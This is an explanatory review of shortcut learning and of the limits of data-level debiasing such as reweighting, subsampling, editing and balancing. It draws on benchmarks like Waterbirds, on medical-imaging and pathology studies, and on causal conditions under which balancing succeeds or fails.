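# Limits of data-level debiasing when spurious cues are subtle, numerous or entangled with core features

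## Core features, spurious cues and the data-level repairs

A spurious correlation in machine learning is a link between part of the input and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold afterwards. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the standard example of image classifiers that recognise cows in a pasture but fail on cows at a beach, because they relied on the grass. The animal's shape is the *core feature*, whose relation to the label holds in both training and deployment. The grass is a *spurious cue*, which predicts the label in training but may not in deployment. A cue that a model has come to rely on is a *shortcut*. A held-out test set from the same pool as the training data cannot expose a shortcut, because the cue and the label occur together there too.

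*Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples, without correcting for bias. Data-level debiasing mainly changes the examples, or how much each one counts, rather than the model, so that the spurious cue no longer predicts the label.

### The Waterbirds images

Much of the research uses one small benchmark. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto scenes from another: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird. The cue is the background, which matches the bird in 95% of the training images. A *group* is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four. Roder and Schweighofer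 (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, and *ExMap* (2024) give the same sizes:

| Group | Training images | Share of the data | Weight that equalizes the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.34 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 21.4 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1.13 |

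A classifier that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, an accuracy of 95.0%, but would get every image in the two middle rows wrong. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, would therefore be zero.

Real classifiers are less extreme. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it fitted the training set perfectly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average can stay high because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only about 1.2 percentage points.

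Large pretrained models can also have this problem. Roder and Schweighofer tested Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, on the task without training it on the images. Although they prompted it to ignore the background, it scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on its worst group.

### Why ordinary training takes the cue

The bird alone determines the label in Waterbirds, so a classifier that used only the bird could reach zero training loss, and the background would add no information. The usual explanation, that a model uses a spurious cue because the cue improves its predictions, therefore does not apply here.

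Networks rely on spurious cues partly because they learn simple features first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. The trained networks used the digit and ignored the photograph. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found a similar pattern on Waterbirds, where a network's response to the background alone converged much faster than its response to the bird alone.

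Their analysis, for a simplified model of a network, gives a condition for this. The cue dominates early training whenever

β_cue × (2α − 1) > β_core,

where α is the share of examples whose cue agrees with the label and each β is the strength of a feature's signal. In Waterbirds α is 0.95 and the factor is 0.9, so a background only slightly stronger than the bird is enough. A cue that agreed with the label 60% of the time would have to be more than five times as strong as the core feature.

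The results of very short training fit this picture. After a single pass through the data, Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary model had 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% on its worst group. (Some of that is probably class imbalance, since 77% of the training images show landbirds.)

The amount of training data also affects which features a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where a model takes a fixed number of bits to describe, plus extra bits for each label it predicts imperfectly. A simple cue takes fewer bits to describe than the core feature but more bits per example. The core feature gives the shorter total once the number of examples exceeds the difference in description length divided by the difference in bits per example. However, with still more data, complicated cues that took too many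 bits to describe for a small dataset can also shorten the total. The paper's experiments followed the predicted order, but they used coloured digits with watermarks, which are very different from photographs.

The rest of the answer concerns the *margin*, roughly how far an example sits on the correct side of the decision boundary. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual loss moves towards the solution that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given size of weights. This solution can give a predictive feature no weight, although large-margin classifiers are often said to spread their weight over every predictive feature. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows this with a four-point example in which the core feature is +1 or −1 and the cue is +B or −B. An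 example whose cue agrees with its label has margin w_core + B·w_cue, and one whose cue disagrees has margin w_core − B·w_cue. Any nonzero cue weight raises one margin and lowers the other by the same amount, so the smallest margin is largest when the cue weight is zero.

In practice, this fails because birds vary. The more birds a classifier must separate by their appearance, the larger the weights it needs. It can use smaller weights if it classifies the 4,555 cue-aligned images by background and fits the 240 cue-conflicting ones individually. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this for a linear model. They also trained one on 1,000 examples with a perfect core feature and a cue that was right 90% of the time but ten times larger in scale. The model used noise to memorize the conflicting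 examples, and reached 100% accuracy in training but under 40% on test data where the cue was right only 10% of the time.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that in linear networks the cue can dominate the output even when the training loss limits margins, so margins are not the whole cause. The type of gradient descent may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) derives that full-batch descent favours shortcuts and mini-batch descent favours core features. But mini-batches cannot be much of a safeguard, since Sagawa and colleagues trained with mini-batches of 128 and still got 60.0%.

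In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues took a dataset with equal numbers of cue-aligned and cue-conflicting images and duplicated the aligned ones until the ratio was ten to one. Duplication does not change the geometry of the data, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. The network still relied more on the cue, because gradient descent picks up the correlation in its first steps and loses it extremely slowly. Imbalanced proportions alone can therefore increase reliance on a cue, and practitioners can change those proportions.

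### Four families of repair

Surveys define "data-level" differently. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) counts reweighting as a data-centric method, while *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates it from methods that modify the dataset. The wider definition is more useful here because giving a training example a weight of two has much the same effect as adding a second copy of it.

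The most direct repair is to label the cue in every example, then resample or reweight the data so that cue and label are statistically independent. For Waterbirds, weighting each image by N/(4n), where N is the total number of images and n is the number in that image's group, gives each of the four groups the same total weight, 1,198.75. The table above lists these weights. One waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, and *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) warns that training can become unstable when a few examples carry very large weights. The alternative is to subsample every group to 56 images, which keeps 224 images and discards 95% of the data.

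Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large networks, uses the same group labels but shifts weight during training towards the groups with the highest current loss. In their tuned comparison on Waterbirds, it reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 88.0% for fixed balancing weights and 63.7% for ordinary training.

When the cue is unlabelled, a *bias model* can stand in for the cue labels. This auxiliary model is meant to predict the class from the cue alone, so its errors should identify the examples where the cue and the class label disagree. *Just Train Twice* (2021), the best-known two-stage version, trains one model briefly, then trains a second with the examples the first got wrong repeated many times.

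Another option is to delete the examples from which a model learns the cue and train normally on the rest. Fazla and Hashemi kept 10% of Waterbirds and improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33 points over ordinary training. They also found that the standard scores for an example's difficulty mostly reflect its background, so this approach can fail if the score is poorly chosen.

Editing changes the examples themselves. A *counterfactual edit* is meant to alter one feature and keep everything else the same. Roder and Schweighofer cut out each bird, fill the hole in the scene and paste the bird onto other scenes. Their method still works when the training set has no cue-conflicting images. In that test, it beat the next-best method by 13.1 points of worst-group accuracy, while GroupDRO fell from 82.2% to 27.6% because upweighting a group has no effect when it contains no examples.

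### What the repairs take for granted

Each family depends on something about the cue that Waterbirds supplies by construction:

- Someone can observe the cue in every example. Sagawa and colleagues knew each background because they had chosen it.
- The cue and the core feature are separable. In Waterbirds they occupy different pixels, and a mask marks the border. Many datasets have entangled features instead, which depend on both the label and the spurious attribute.
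- An edit can change the cue alone. A new forest behind a duck leaves the duck as it was.
- A bias model's errors reveal the cue. This needs the model to learn the cue well before it learns the core feature.

Balancing relies mainly on the first two assumptions, editing on the second and third, and two-stage reweighting on the last. Deletion needs either cue labels or a score that distinguishes the cue from the core feature. None of the four assumptions can be relied on outside a constructed benchmark. Even the last has counterexamples, though it seems to follow directly from simplicity bias. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built datasets on which networks learn the cue and the core feature at the same time. They also found that the two are encoded in largely separate sets of neurons, which helps explain why retraining only the last layer on balanced data can work.

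### How well simple balancing did in 2021

When the assumptions hold, crude methods work well. The standard evidence comes from Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021). *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* compared plain balancing with the specialized methods of the time on four benchmarks: Waterbirds, CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the cue), MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the cue) and CivilComments (toxic comments, with mentions of identity groups as the cue). The study tuned every method over 50 hyperparameter settings.

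| Method | Cue labels in training | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | Mean of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5 | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 | 67.5 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting to equal groups | Yes | 87.6 | 69.6 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling to equal groups | Yes | 89.1 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 87.1 | 78.0 | 80.5 |

The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent. Subsampling came within two points of GroupDRO on average and took about a seventh of the time per epoch. On Waterbirds it had the highest score of all, from 224 images and a pretrained network. (Anyone who checks the group sizes in that paper will find the names of the birds and backgrounds exchanged.)

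However, the Waterbirds gain is smaller than it appears in other papers. Balancing adds 3.6 points to ordinary training, which already scores 85.5% in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, compared with 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' first experiment. Much of the difference between those baselines probably comes from tuning, because Idrissi and colleagues chose every model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data.

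MultiNLI is the exception. Negation words appear in only about 7% of its training examples, and 76% of those examples are contradictions, compared with a third of the dataset as a whole. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that full balancing is too aggressive for such a mild cue, because subsampling discards most of the data, and early-stopped reweighting has a similar effect, to remove a correlation that was doing limited harm. GroupDRO, on this account, can correct for the cue less aggressively. The conjecture concerns only one dataset, but it is the only one of the four where the cue does not dominate.

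All of these scores come from models that Idrissi and colleagues selected on a validation set with the cue labelled, so even the methods that train without cue labels needed someone to identify the cue before model selection. When the researchers selected by average accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for group subsampling, 14.9 for GroupDRO and 19.7 for Just Train Twice.

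## Finding and naming the cues

Idrissi and colleagues could balance their four benchmarks because earlier researchers had named the cue in each one. With a new dataset, a practitioner first has to decide which features are spurious. Measuring which features predict the label is not enough, because core features predict it too, and the training data may contain nothing that distinguishes them from spurious ones.

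### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose each image has two features, A and B, each of which matches a binary label in 80% of images. The features are independent given the label, so both match it in 64% of images, exactly one does in 32%, and neither does in 4%. Suppose also that half the images come from each of two hospitals, and that nobody recorded which hospital each image came from.

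In one possible world, A is the core feature. It agrees with the label 80% of the time in both hospitals, while B agrees 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second. In the other world, A and B swap roles. The pooled data are identical:

| Features that agree with the label | Hospital 1, if A is core | Hospital 2, if A is core | Pooled, if A is core | Pooled, if B is core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
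| Both | 72% | 56% | 64% | 64% |
| Only A | 8% | 24% | 16% | 16% |
| Only B | 18% | 14% | 16% | 16% |
| Neither | 2% | 6% | 4% | 4% |

The percentages come from *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023), which studies the problem for graphs such as molecules. An algorithm that receives only the pooled images cannot distinguish the two worlds, so it must fail in at least one. If the cue's agreement with the label falls to 10% in deployment, a classifier that uses the core feature keeps its 80% accuracy and one that uses the cue gets 10%. A classifier that weights both equally, and picks at random when they disagree, gets 45%. Collecting more images in the same way would only make the estimates of the same four percentages more precise.

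The two features need not be equally predictive. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) used features that agree with the label 75% and 85% of the time. They proved more generally that whenever spurious features are related to the label, exactly the same data could have been generated under a different division into core and spurious features, in which at least part of the spurious ones count as core.

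They also built a dataset for each world from coloured handwritten digits. In both training sets, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and its colour agrees 85% of the time. Shape is the core feature and colour the spurious cue in the first dataset, a common benchmark called CMNIST. The roles are swapped in the second. In the test images, the spurious cue agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

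| Method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Invariant risk minimization looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment (a source of data, such as a hospital). EIIL first estimates the environments from the errors of an ordinary model. It treated shape as the stable feature in both the usual benchmark and a second dataset, and this happened to be right only in the benchmark. Its 67.2% there is therefore weak evidence that a method can find the core feature unaided.

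### Side information that settles it

Recording the hospital would resolve the first example, because A's agreement would be 80% in both places and B's would not. Lin and colleagues give two conditions that side information Z, such as a time, a place or a camera model, must meet for their method to identify the core features:

- Once the core features are known, Z adds nothing about the label: H(Y | core, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | core) for every way ρ of splitting the data by Z. Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the label Y.
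- For every spurious feature, some split by Z changes how well the feature predicts the label: H(Y | cue) − H(Y | cue, ρ(Z)) is above zero by some fixed margin.

The first condition rules out many splits that a method might derive from the images and labels. For example, if the training set is split by whether feature A agrees with the label, A predicts the label perfectly in one group and is always wrong in the other, so it looks completely unstable even if it is a core feature. EIIL, which learns a separate weight for each example, can fail in this way.

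Ordinary metadata can also violate the condition. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues trained models to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa, then tested them on African locations. Ordinary training reached 58.3% accuracy. Their method reached 66.1% with latitude and longitude as side information, but 62.5% with climate variables, which partly predict the land cover itself. The second condition mattered in a smile-detection task on celebrity photographs, where gender was the cue. With one annotated attribute as side information, such as whether the person looks young, worst-case accuracy was about 47.6%, no better than with ordinary training. With seven attributes, it was 67.3%.

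More environments are not much use if the cue behaves similarly in all of them. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed a linear model with d features, of which k dimensions are core. For one structured kind of shift, the number of examples needed per environment grows as

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments and γ is how far the cue's average value differs between them. Halving that difference quadruples the data needed, and at zero no amount may be enough. Two hospitals with different scanners can therefore be more informative than ten with the same one. Zhou and colleagues also constructed cases where the environments do identify the core feature but no efficient algorithm can find it. That result assumes that a related search problem is hard, and it describes a worst case, so its practical importance is unclear.

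An assumption about the cue can sometimes replace side information. Chen and colleagues assume that the cue is either stronger than the core feature in every environment or weaker in every one. This excludes the 80% example, in which the cue is stronger in one hospital and weaker in the other. They write that the assumption also resolves Lin and colleagues' example, but this seems to require knowing whether the cue or the core feature is stronger. With agreement rates of 75% and 85%, the cue is always stronger in one world and always weaker in the other, so both worlds satisfy the assumption.

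### Gender cues in ordinary photographs

Even a cue with a name may have no particular place in the image. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers to predict whether annotations described the person in a photograph as male or female. They altered the images in various ways, and trained and tested a separate classifier on each version. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image from one class above a random image from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes:

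| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.934 |
| Person on a black background | 0.927 |
| Scene with the person's outline filled in | 0.796 |
| List of the objects present | 0.754 |
| Person's silhouette | 0.748 |
| Scene with a rectangle over the person | 0.708 |
| Positions of 17 body keypoints | 0.648 |
| Image reduced to 7×7 pixels | 0.592 |
| Average red, green and blue values | 0.580 |

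The last row uses three numbers per photograph. Meister and colleagues suggest that colour is predictive because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups of lighter-skinned people. Body position helps because the people labelled male are more often small and in motion. These patterns also appear in a second collection, OpenImages, where average colour gave an AUC of 0.591 and a classifier trained on COCO images with rectangles over the people still scored 0.607.

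A mask over the person therefore removes the most obvious cue but leaves many weaker ones. Blurring only the face would presumably leave more. Reducing the images to 28×28 pixels in greyscale brought the classifier close to chance, at 0.519, but an object recognizer could hardly use such images either. Some of the cues are objects that a recognition model needs to see in its training images. Handbags and hair driers predict one label, while skateboards and ties predict the other.

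Meister and colleagues also examined an existing adversarial method, in which a network learns to delete the pixels that reveal gender. Of the pixels it deleted, 76.8% were in the background and the rest were on the person. These are shares of pixels, although the paper describes them as shares of removed information. People fill only about 13% to 18% of a COCO image on average, so even random deletion would mostly hit the background. The 76.8% figure is therefore better evidence of how much of the background such a method destroys than of where the gender cues are. On average, the method deleted about a fifth of the background.

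The study does not claim that any of these cues is harmful, or that a model trained for another task will use them. It also does not treat a high AUC as a measure of unfairness. The researchers reject automated gender recognition as an application, and use the classifier only to find differences between the two sets of images. They conclude that trying to remove every such cue is futile, and recommend methods that use the gender labels explicitly, with accuracy reported for each group.

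### Medical cues that survive cleaning

Some medical cues are easy to see once someone looks for them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists surgical markings on skin, chest drains, and the letters that mark left and right on X-rays. A patient's race is much harder to locate. Radiologists generally cannot tell it from a chest X-ray, but the networks that Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) predicted self-reported race with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from other datasets.

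Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out how. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing bone density information made almost no difference. Networks still scored 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred images and 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy ones, and they usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with all of it. The researchers could not identify any image feature that explained the result.

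Whether a disease classifier picks up this signal is a separate question. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained networks to diagnose disease, froze them, and fitted a new output layer to predict race from what they had learned. The AUC was 0.639 on X-rays from the same hospital and 0.623 on those from another, far below what networks trained to recognize race can achieve. They also tested three ways of cleaning the images. At the second hospital the results were:

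| Preprocessing | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Contrast equalization | 0.624 | 0.738 |
| Cropping to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Masking everything outside the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Masking hid the most information about race but also reduced diagnostic accuracy the most. Cropping was the better compromise, though race could still be predicted better than chance. At the original hospital, none of the three methods changed diagnostic accuracy much.

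A detectable cue does not necessarily explain a difference in error rates between groups. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models in each of two hospitals. No model was significantly better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones for one race than for another. Yet with the same decision threshold for all patients, 107 of the models in one hospital and 54 in the other had significantly different false positive rates between races. The pattern also held for models built on encoders that the researchers had pretrained on race-balanced data, and even on an encoder with random weights. Someone who took the difference in false positive rates as proof of a racial shortcut might therefore rebalance the training data for little benefit. Lotfinia and colleagues advise checking each group's threshold before retraining.

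In tissue slides, the spurious cue is often the hospital, because laboratories use different dyes, staining procedures and scanners. The usual remedy, stain normalization, adjusts every image to a common colour standard. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which hospital had submitted a slide to a large public cancer archive. The average AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998 for six types of cancer, and stayed above 0.850 with every normalization method they tried.

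The hospital can act as a shortcut because patients differ between hospitals too. In Howard and colleagues' data, cancer stage varied by hospital for all six cancer types. They compared ordinary cross-validation with a version that kept all slides from a hospital in either the training set or the validation set. The stricter version lowered the AUC for 58 clinical features by 0.069 on average, and 20 of the 56 features that had seemed predictable under ordinary cross-validation no longer were.

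Pathology models pretrained on large collections of slides still pick up differences between medical centres. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten such models. For each image, the study took the 50 nearest neighbours in the model's feature space and counted how many showed the same cancer and how many came from the same centre. Same-cancer neighbours outnumbered same-centre neighbours in only one of the ten models. A simple classifier trained on the features of Phikon-v2, one of the other nine, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

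Normalization helps these models unevenly. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, found that it reduced one model's accuracy at telling 13 hospitals apart from 67.5% to 50.0%, but slightly raised another's on colon slides. They also ran an extreme test in which each hospital supplied one subtype of sarcoma for training and the other for testing. Accuracy with one model fell to 22.4%, from 94.0% under an ordinary split. Normalization may also damage the core feature. *SemaNorm* (2026) reports that conventional methods shift the features of even models robust to staining, which suggests that these methods change more than colour.

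Removal works better when the hospital is labelled. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, added a small network to each of 11 pretrained models and trained it to keep information about the disease while preventing a second classifier from identifying the hospital. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.82–0.99 to 0.49–0.76, and accuracy on the disease barely changed. However, the study covered only four hospitals, and the lower scores appear to come from the same classifier the network was trained against, so a new classifier might recover more information about the hospital.

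Another option is to collect images that separate the cue from the tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses images of the same tissue with different stains or scanners. These matched images are similar to the side information that *ZIN* requires, but they cannot reveal differences between patients at different hospitals.

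### Tools that propose candidate cues

Text is an easier place to search automatically, because a program can test for many of its cues. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a tool that works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. It writes each as a short rule that is true or false of any text, such as whether a sentence contains "no", "not" or "never".
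2. A second model checks that the rules work as described, and the tool merges near-duplicates.
3. Statistical tests keep the rules that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
4. The tool edits the pattern out of some examples and keeps the rule if the classifier then becomes less confident in the associated label.

On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair benchmark, the first step produced 625 candidates, the second left 172 and the third selected 10. They included the cues researchers had already found by hand, namely negation and the number of words the two sentences share. The language model BERT relied on nine of the 10, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on the cue most strongly correlated with a label, which is "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, so a strong correlation in the data is a poor guide to what a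 particular model has learned.

The rules can also replace cue labels. On the toxicity benchmark CivilComments, they recovered six of the eight annotated identity groups, missing "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava used the rules to define groups and retrained BERT's last layer on balanced data. This raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier work had reached with groups labelled by hand. When they instead used the ten single words most associated with a label, all ten were insults and worst-group accuracy was 64.8%.

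But UNMASK's list for CivilComments includes derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid", and this rule had the largest effect of the ten on both classifiers. An insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so many people would call it a core feature. The statistical tests cannot distinguish core features from spurious ones, because core features also predict the label and good classifiers also rely on them. UNMASK identifies patterns as spurious mainly in its first step, using the language model's understanding of the task. That understanding is a form of side information, and someone needs to check it.

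A tool that outputs readable rules also misses cues that such rules cannot express. Ravuru and Srivastava mention topic, style and other cues that depend on meaning, and the rules may also be unable to describe the traces that one language model leaves in text written for another. An empty result is therefore ambiguous. On one part of a benchmark for reward models, which score chatbot answers, none of 95 candidates survived, and the researchers could not tell whether the data contained no surface cues or only cues that their rules could not describe.

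Tools for images have a similar limit. *RadDiff* (2026) describes the differences between two sets of radiology images in ordinary language. The paper compares chest X-rays of White and Asian patients and concludes that models recognize race largely through non-biological factors, such as how the images were taken. Such factors are probably part of the explanation, but Gichoya and colleagues found that models could still recognize race when all the training images came from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location. If a practitioner balanced the data on the differences that *RadDiff* can describe, a classifier could still use the others.

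## Balancing the data on one labelled cue

When someone has decided which feature is spurious and recorded its value in every training example, balancing the data is the simplest repair, and its theory is fairly well developed. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) derived conditions under which balancing works and ran experiments in which it fails. Whether it works depends on how the label, the cue and the rest of the input came to be associated, which cannot be determined from the number of examples in each group.

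### What the weights change

Let X be the input, Y the label and Z the spurious attribute, such as the type of background in a photograph. (In the previous section, Z stood for side information.) If the training examples follow a distribution P, *joint balancing* replaces it with

Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) × P(Y)P(Z) / P(Y, Z).

The fraction is the weight of an example. It divides how often a combination of label and attribute would occur if the two were independent by how often it does occur. In Waterbirds, the weights are 0.78 for a landbird on land, 5.2 for a landbird on water, 14.7 for a waterbird on land and 0.27 for a waterbird on water. After weighting, 74% of the landbirds and 74% of the waterbirds have a land background, so the background no longer predicts the type of bird. Giving every group the same total weight also removes this correlation, but it changes the overall share of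 each bird type and each background to one half.

The weights depend only on Y and Z, so balancing does not change the mix of images within each group: Q(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Y, Z). It therefore cannot fix problems within the groups.

Balancing the classes alone is not enough, and can make the split between examples with and without the cue more uneven. Suppose a quarter of the examples are positive and all of them have the cue, while a third of the negative examples have it. Half of the data then has the cue. Giving the two classes equal weight raises that share to two thirds and leaves the cue's frequency within each class unchanged.

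Counting examples works when the attribute has only a few values. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the border of each photograph as the attribute, so nearly every group would have contained a single image. They instead trained a model to predict the label from the border and weighted each example by P(Y)/P(Y | Z), which equals the fraction above. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* uses permutation weighting, which shuffles the labels to imitate data in which cue and label are independent, trains a classifier to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, and uses that classifier to compute the weights.

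A less demanding variant, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains a network normally on all the data and then refits only its last layer on a balanced held-out set. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains, this assumes that the network has already learned the core feature and that only the last layer gives the cue too much weight. Because the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set, the set can be tiny when the cue is strong.

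### When balancing is enough

The conditions use a division of the input into three parts, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, introduced. For a classifier that identifies bears in wildlife photographs, the parts are:

- C, the core feature, which has a causal link to the label but none to the attribute. An example is the shape of the animal.
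- B, the part with a causal link to the attribute but none to the label, such as the snow behind the animal.
- E, the *entangled feature*, which has causal links to both. Fur colour is an example if it depends on the species and also on where the animal lives.

Text can have entangled features too. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a film's rating from a review, with genre as the spurious attribute. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres, whether his name appears in a review depends on both the rating and the genre.

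Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing succeeds if two conditions hold in the original data, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given":

- (B, E) ⊥ (Y, C) | Z. Once the attribute is known, the other two parts of the input carry no further information about the label or the core feature.
- C ⊥ Z | Y. Once the label is known, the core feature carries no information about the attribute.

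The best classifier on the balanced data then uses only the core feature. Its expected loss stays the same in any deployment where P(Z | Y) changes but the share of each label and the inputs within each group do not. No other classifier has a lower worst-case loss over all such deployments, because none does better on the balanced data, which are one of them. (The paper goes further and calls the classifier optimal in every such deployment. That is too strong, since a classifier that used the cue would do better wherever the cue happened to be reliable.)

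Waterbirds meets both conditions almost by construction. Whether a water scene is a lake or an ocean gives no information about the bird, and a waterbird's species gives none about its background. In Puli and colleagues' version of the dataset, the background matched the bird in 90% of training images and 10% of test images. A model trained the ordinary way reached 66% test accuracy, while one trained on data with no link between bird and background reached 90%.

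The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may also work on data that violate them. They also concern the best possible classifier, but a real network needs a representation from which its final layers can separate the core feature, and balancing does not guarantee one. Schrouff and colleagues suspect this is why refitting the last layer succeeds only with networks pretrained on large datasets.

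### Four causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Schrouff and colleagues tested balancing on data from four graphs, using modified handwritten digits (MNIST) for three of them and Amazon reviews for the other. They measured accuracy on data like the training set and on a neutral test set, in which the added cues are independent of the label. All figures are percentages:

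| How the data arise | Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on neutral data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes features, purely spurious cue | Unbalanced | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 |
| Label causes features, purely spurious cue | Jointly balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Features cause label, purely spurious cue | Only classes balanced | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 |
| Features cause label, purely spurious cue | Jointly balanced | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 |
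| Second, unobserved factor | Jointly balanced | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Entangled feature | Jointly balanced | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 |

(The paper's formula for the last column groups images by attribute alone. A model with 0% on half of the neutral data could not score 67.2% overall, so the groups must be combinations of label and attribute.)

**The label causes the features.** The task was to classify digits as below five or not. A strip of coloured noise at the top of the image was red for 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones. An unobserved common cause links colour and label, but nothing in the image depends on both, so the two conditions hold. Balancing the data more than doubled worst-group accuracy. A classifier trained to predict the colour from the internal representation of the network trained on balanced data did no better than chance.

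**The features cause the label.** The model predicts whether readers will vote a review helpful, so the text comes before the vote and influences it. The added cue was a suffix on common words such as "the" and "my", linked to the votes through an unobserved common cause. The second condition now fails, as explained below. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy by about 31 points, to 39.9%, which is still worse than guessing at random between two classes.

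Schrouff and colleagues treat the fall from 65.8% to 57.4% as a loss caused by balancing. But some of the 65.8% must have come from the cue, and the balanced model did slightly better on neutral data. These figures are therefore weak evidence that balancing discarded useful information, although there are theoretical reasons to expect that it does.

**A second factor goes unobserved.** The researchers added a green cross to the left or right of the digit images, linked its position to the label, and then balanced the data only on colour. The cross violates the first condition because it still predicts the label when the colour is known. Accuracy fell by 12 points on test images where the cross's position was random. The size of this fall is hard to interpret because the network may not have been well trained. It scored 76.9% on the training data, but from the stated proportions, a rule that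 used only the cross should score about 85%.

**The colour is entangled.** In the last experiment, the noise was blue if either the label or the attribute was 1, and red if both were 0. The attribute and the label were independent in training, as balancing requires, but the model still misclassified every image in one group.

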